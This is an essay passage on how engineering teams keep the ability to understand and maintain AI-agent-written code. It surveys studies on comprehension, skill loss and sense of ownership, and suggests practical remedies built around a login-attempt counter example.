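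The timing of AI-written code can also affect the code that depends on it. If an agent speeds up the page by caching each count for a minute, an attacker who tries 100 passwords a second gets about 6,000 guesses instead of five. And if other code shares the list that holds the counts, an agent that empties the list to save memory also resets everybody's limit. Both edits could leave the function's name, inputs and comment unchanged.

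The identity team could change the function to report an error when it can't count, and test the login page with that database switched off. But the team first has to decide what the page should do when that error occurs. Refusing all login attempts would lock out every customer during a fault, while allowing them would let attackers make unlimited guesses. The agent already made this decision in one line of code, and the owner would have to find that line before they could disagree with the decision.

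### What the experiments measure

No published study seems to have tested the case in which people write a core by hand and agents write the code it depends on. The closest experiments measure how well people understand their own code after using AI, or how well they cope with code they have never seen.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) made that comparison with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The experimenters then planted errors in all three methods, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked participants, who had not known about this task beforehand, to find them.

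| Code that the participant searched | Planted faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chat assistant | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Writing by hand helped, but the larger gap was between code that participants had produced with AI and code they had never seen. An owner who calls an agent's function without having read it is in the same position as participants working with unseen code (bottom row). Those participants also wrongly marked correct code more often, in 12.7% of their markings, compared with 2.4% for their own handwritten code.

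These were single methods, and the assistant was a fairly small model in a chat window. On this scale, AI saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to the search for faults. Nobody knows how the time saved and lost would compare for a login system that an owner has to maintain for five years. The unseen code also contained five planted faults instead of four, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

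Unfamiliar code may be hard to understand whether or not AI wrote it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant, and new participants then extended the results without AI. Whether the earlier developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the new participants took or to the quality of their code. The experiment ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so it doesn't show how readable an agent's code is today, but it suggests that the identity team would also struggle with a `lib` handwritten by a stranger.

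*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how using an agent affects what people know about their own code. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code (an effect size above 0.8, conventionally considered large).

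Everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent's users started with better code, which roughly made up for knowing it less well. This is somewhat reassuring for a team in a hurry. But an identity team that takes over working code and has to change it would also know the code less well, and couldn't tell from the code alone how much that would hinder them. Novices with the agent submitted games as accurate as those of stronger programmers, so the quality of a pull request is weak evidence of whether its submitter could maintain it.

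Reading the agent's changes was associated with better understanding. Students who accepted its edits file by file averaged 77.7% on the questions, compared with 61.5% for those who accepted edits by typing their next request. But the groups had only seven and six students, and those in the first were better programmers to begin with. Even the first group scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves, which is some support for human authorship.

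In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues found a smaller gap among 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers. Each participant did one task with AI and one without, then answered questions about the code. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. But participants completed more than twice as much of the task with AI, so they probably had more code to remember.

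Oertel and colleagues also summarise two smaller studies of existing programs. Qiao and colleagues found that Copilot improved 15 people's performance but not their comprehension of the code base, while Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people.

### What AI assistance does to skill

An owner needs general skill as well as knowledge of the particular program. The best-known trial of how AI affects that skill is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), carried out at Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 experienced Python users to learn an unfamiliar library with or without a chat assistant. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

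Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that AI users scored "17 percent lower", but the averages it gives, 50% and 67%, are 17 percentage points apart, so the AI users' scores were about a quarter lower. The original paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. On either figure, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). AI didn't make people significantly faster.

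The largest gap was in debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them themselves. This is worrying because owners matter most when something has gone wrong. Anthropic says in its summary of the trial that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

The trial tested how people learn something new over about an hour. It didn't test whether an engineer who has worked on login code for ten years forgets how to read it. Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with agents than with their chat assistant, because an agent's user has even less to think through, but they didn't test that either.

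### Feeling like an owner

People may look after code less well if it doesn't feel like theirs. In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had developers (30 of them, according to Camargo's 2026 paper *It Is Not My Code Anymore*) program with AI assistants at three levels of autonomy, from minimal help to writing the complete code. The developers' sense that the code was theirs fell with each increase in the AI's contribution. Their sense of responsibility fell between the low and medium levels, but they kept some of it throughout.

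In another experiment, students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% among those without AI, according to *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). Product teams may define ownership differently. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) attributed ownership to whoever set the intent and guided the process.

Developers in Seo and colleagues' study remained willing to accept accountability for code in a live system, no matter how little it felt like their own. But an owner can sincerely take responsibility for code that they couldn't explain or repair. The 22 participants in a focus group that Oertel and colleagues cite described taking responsibility for code without understanding it as a risk to the organisation, separate from any loss of skill.

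Some developers merge code they don't understand, but it is hard to say how often, because the studies below give no rate for professional teams. Many of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they approve changes without close review, but an expert may understand a small change at a glance. In Oertel and colleagues' interviews, ten of 33 participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Ahmad's analysis of 621 student diaries, which Oertel and colleagues cite, identified accepting code as a black box as one way that gaps in understanding build up.

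### Remedies

Rewriting part of the surrounding code by hand has the most direct support. It is a small version of Naur's advice to start afresh, and people in the experiments knew their handwritten code best. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said that their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for faults later. But programming by hand took about 91% longer in that experiment, after adjusting for differences between tasks and people. The identity team should therefore choose short functions whose errors matter to the login code, such as `failedAttempts`.

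The owner can write their own version of the function, compare it with the agent's, and ship the agent's if it is less likely to contain a serious fault. The owner would see any difference in how the two versions handle a broken database, and would have learned what the function has to do.

Explanation drills take less effort. The monthly check that asks owners to explain changes they approved could also cover the code around `auth`, with questions such as what the login page does if `failedAttempts` is slow. A better test would be for a colleague to plant a few faults in a copy of the repository, as Oertel and colleagues did, and see which ones the owner finds. Asking owners to rate their own understanding is easier, and participants' ratings correlated with how quickly they found faults. But 18 of 33 gave the same rating to their handwritten and AI-assisted code, so ratings alone would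 miss a lot.

Announcing the drills in advance may provide some of their benefit. In three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, those who handed mental work to a tool later did worse on a surprise memory test. The harm almost vanished when people knew about the test beforehand. The experiments didn't involve code, but owners who expect questions about `lib` next week have a reason to pay attention to it now.

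Agents can also explain code, but how much this helps people understand it seems to depend heavily on what they ask. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%, the highest of any group. The four who only had it write code averaged 39%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so this comparison is weak evidence. Balepur and colleagues found nearly the opposite for broad requests. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code, with prompts such as "First, explain the whole project", averaged 63.5%, slightly below even those who pasted in the task description.

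Asking the agent a specific question whose answer the owner can check is probably more useful. The owner could predict what `failedAttempts` returns when the database is down, ask the agent, and then switch off a test database to see which answer was right. Some of the engineers whose writings Ververs and colleagues analysed similarly used agents to trace a request's path through the code.

AI explanations can also mislead owners about how much effort they are making. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers worked out what code did, with and without AI. Access to AI significantly changed their mental load, as measured by reaction times, but not their own ratings of effort.

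It is harder to find out why the code is written as it is. An agent in a new session can read `lib/attempts.ts` and suggest a plausible reason for returning 0, but the agent in the original session may have had a different reason. The shop could require agents to record such decisions in the pull request, where the owner can challenge them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that brings an agent's design decisions to the developer's attention.

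All of these remedies take less work when the code has fewer dependencies. Suppose an owner can correctly predict how any one function behaves in an unusual situation 95% of the time. If a login passes through twelve functions, the chance of predicting all of them correctly is 0.95¹², or about 54%. With four functions, it is about 81%. These figures are invented, and real mistakes tend to cluster in the same difficult places, but each function the team removes from the path is one fewer for the owner to understand. Shorter code helps too. Among the agent's users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, those with fewer lines and fewer comments in their main file understood it better.

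### Keeping owners in practice

Owners who only read and approve code will lose practice at the work that builds skill. Of the AI agents' repair pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined, 76.4% contained no commits by a person. Programmers practise debugging when they make repairs, and debugging was the skill that differed most between groups in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

The identity team could go back to doing some repairs itself. When a customer reports a login fault that can wait an hour, the owner could look for the cause before asking an agent. In an emergency, the agent could fix the live shop first, and the owner could then diagnose the fault in a copy of the code from before the fix. The team would also need to write a few ordinary changes by hand each month, preferably ones that cross from `auth` into `lib`.

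Years of experience do not guarantee an owner's competence. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves one step higher in coding proficiency took about 37% less time to find each fault. Among people with the same ratings, each additional year of professional experience was associated with taking about 5% more time. The result for experience comes from a small sample and may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason to test owners rather than rely only on their years of experience.

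Larger datasets on practice suggest that how people use AI matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those who also appeared on the rosters of two major contests. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI filter out people who have it do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to practise more effectively. These findings are correlations, and solving contest puzzles is quite different from maintaining a login system.

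*AI Cosmos* (2026), a randomised trial with 54 learners, comes closer to offering a usable method. It compared an ordinary assistant with two that withheld complete solutions. Learners gained the most from the withholding assistant that also had them write, run and debug code. The shop could copy this by letting owners use an agent for hints and questions during practice, but not to write the finished function.

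The same practice prepares the next owner. Naur thought that newcomers learn a program's theory by working closely with people who already have it, much as they would learn a musical instrument. The identity team can pass on its understanding of `auth` by having a successor write and repair code beside the current owner. Nobody can pass on an understanding of `lib` until somebody at the shop has learned it, so the team should choose someone to learn it before the original developers of `auth` leave.
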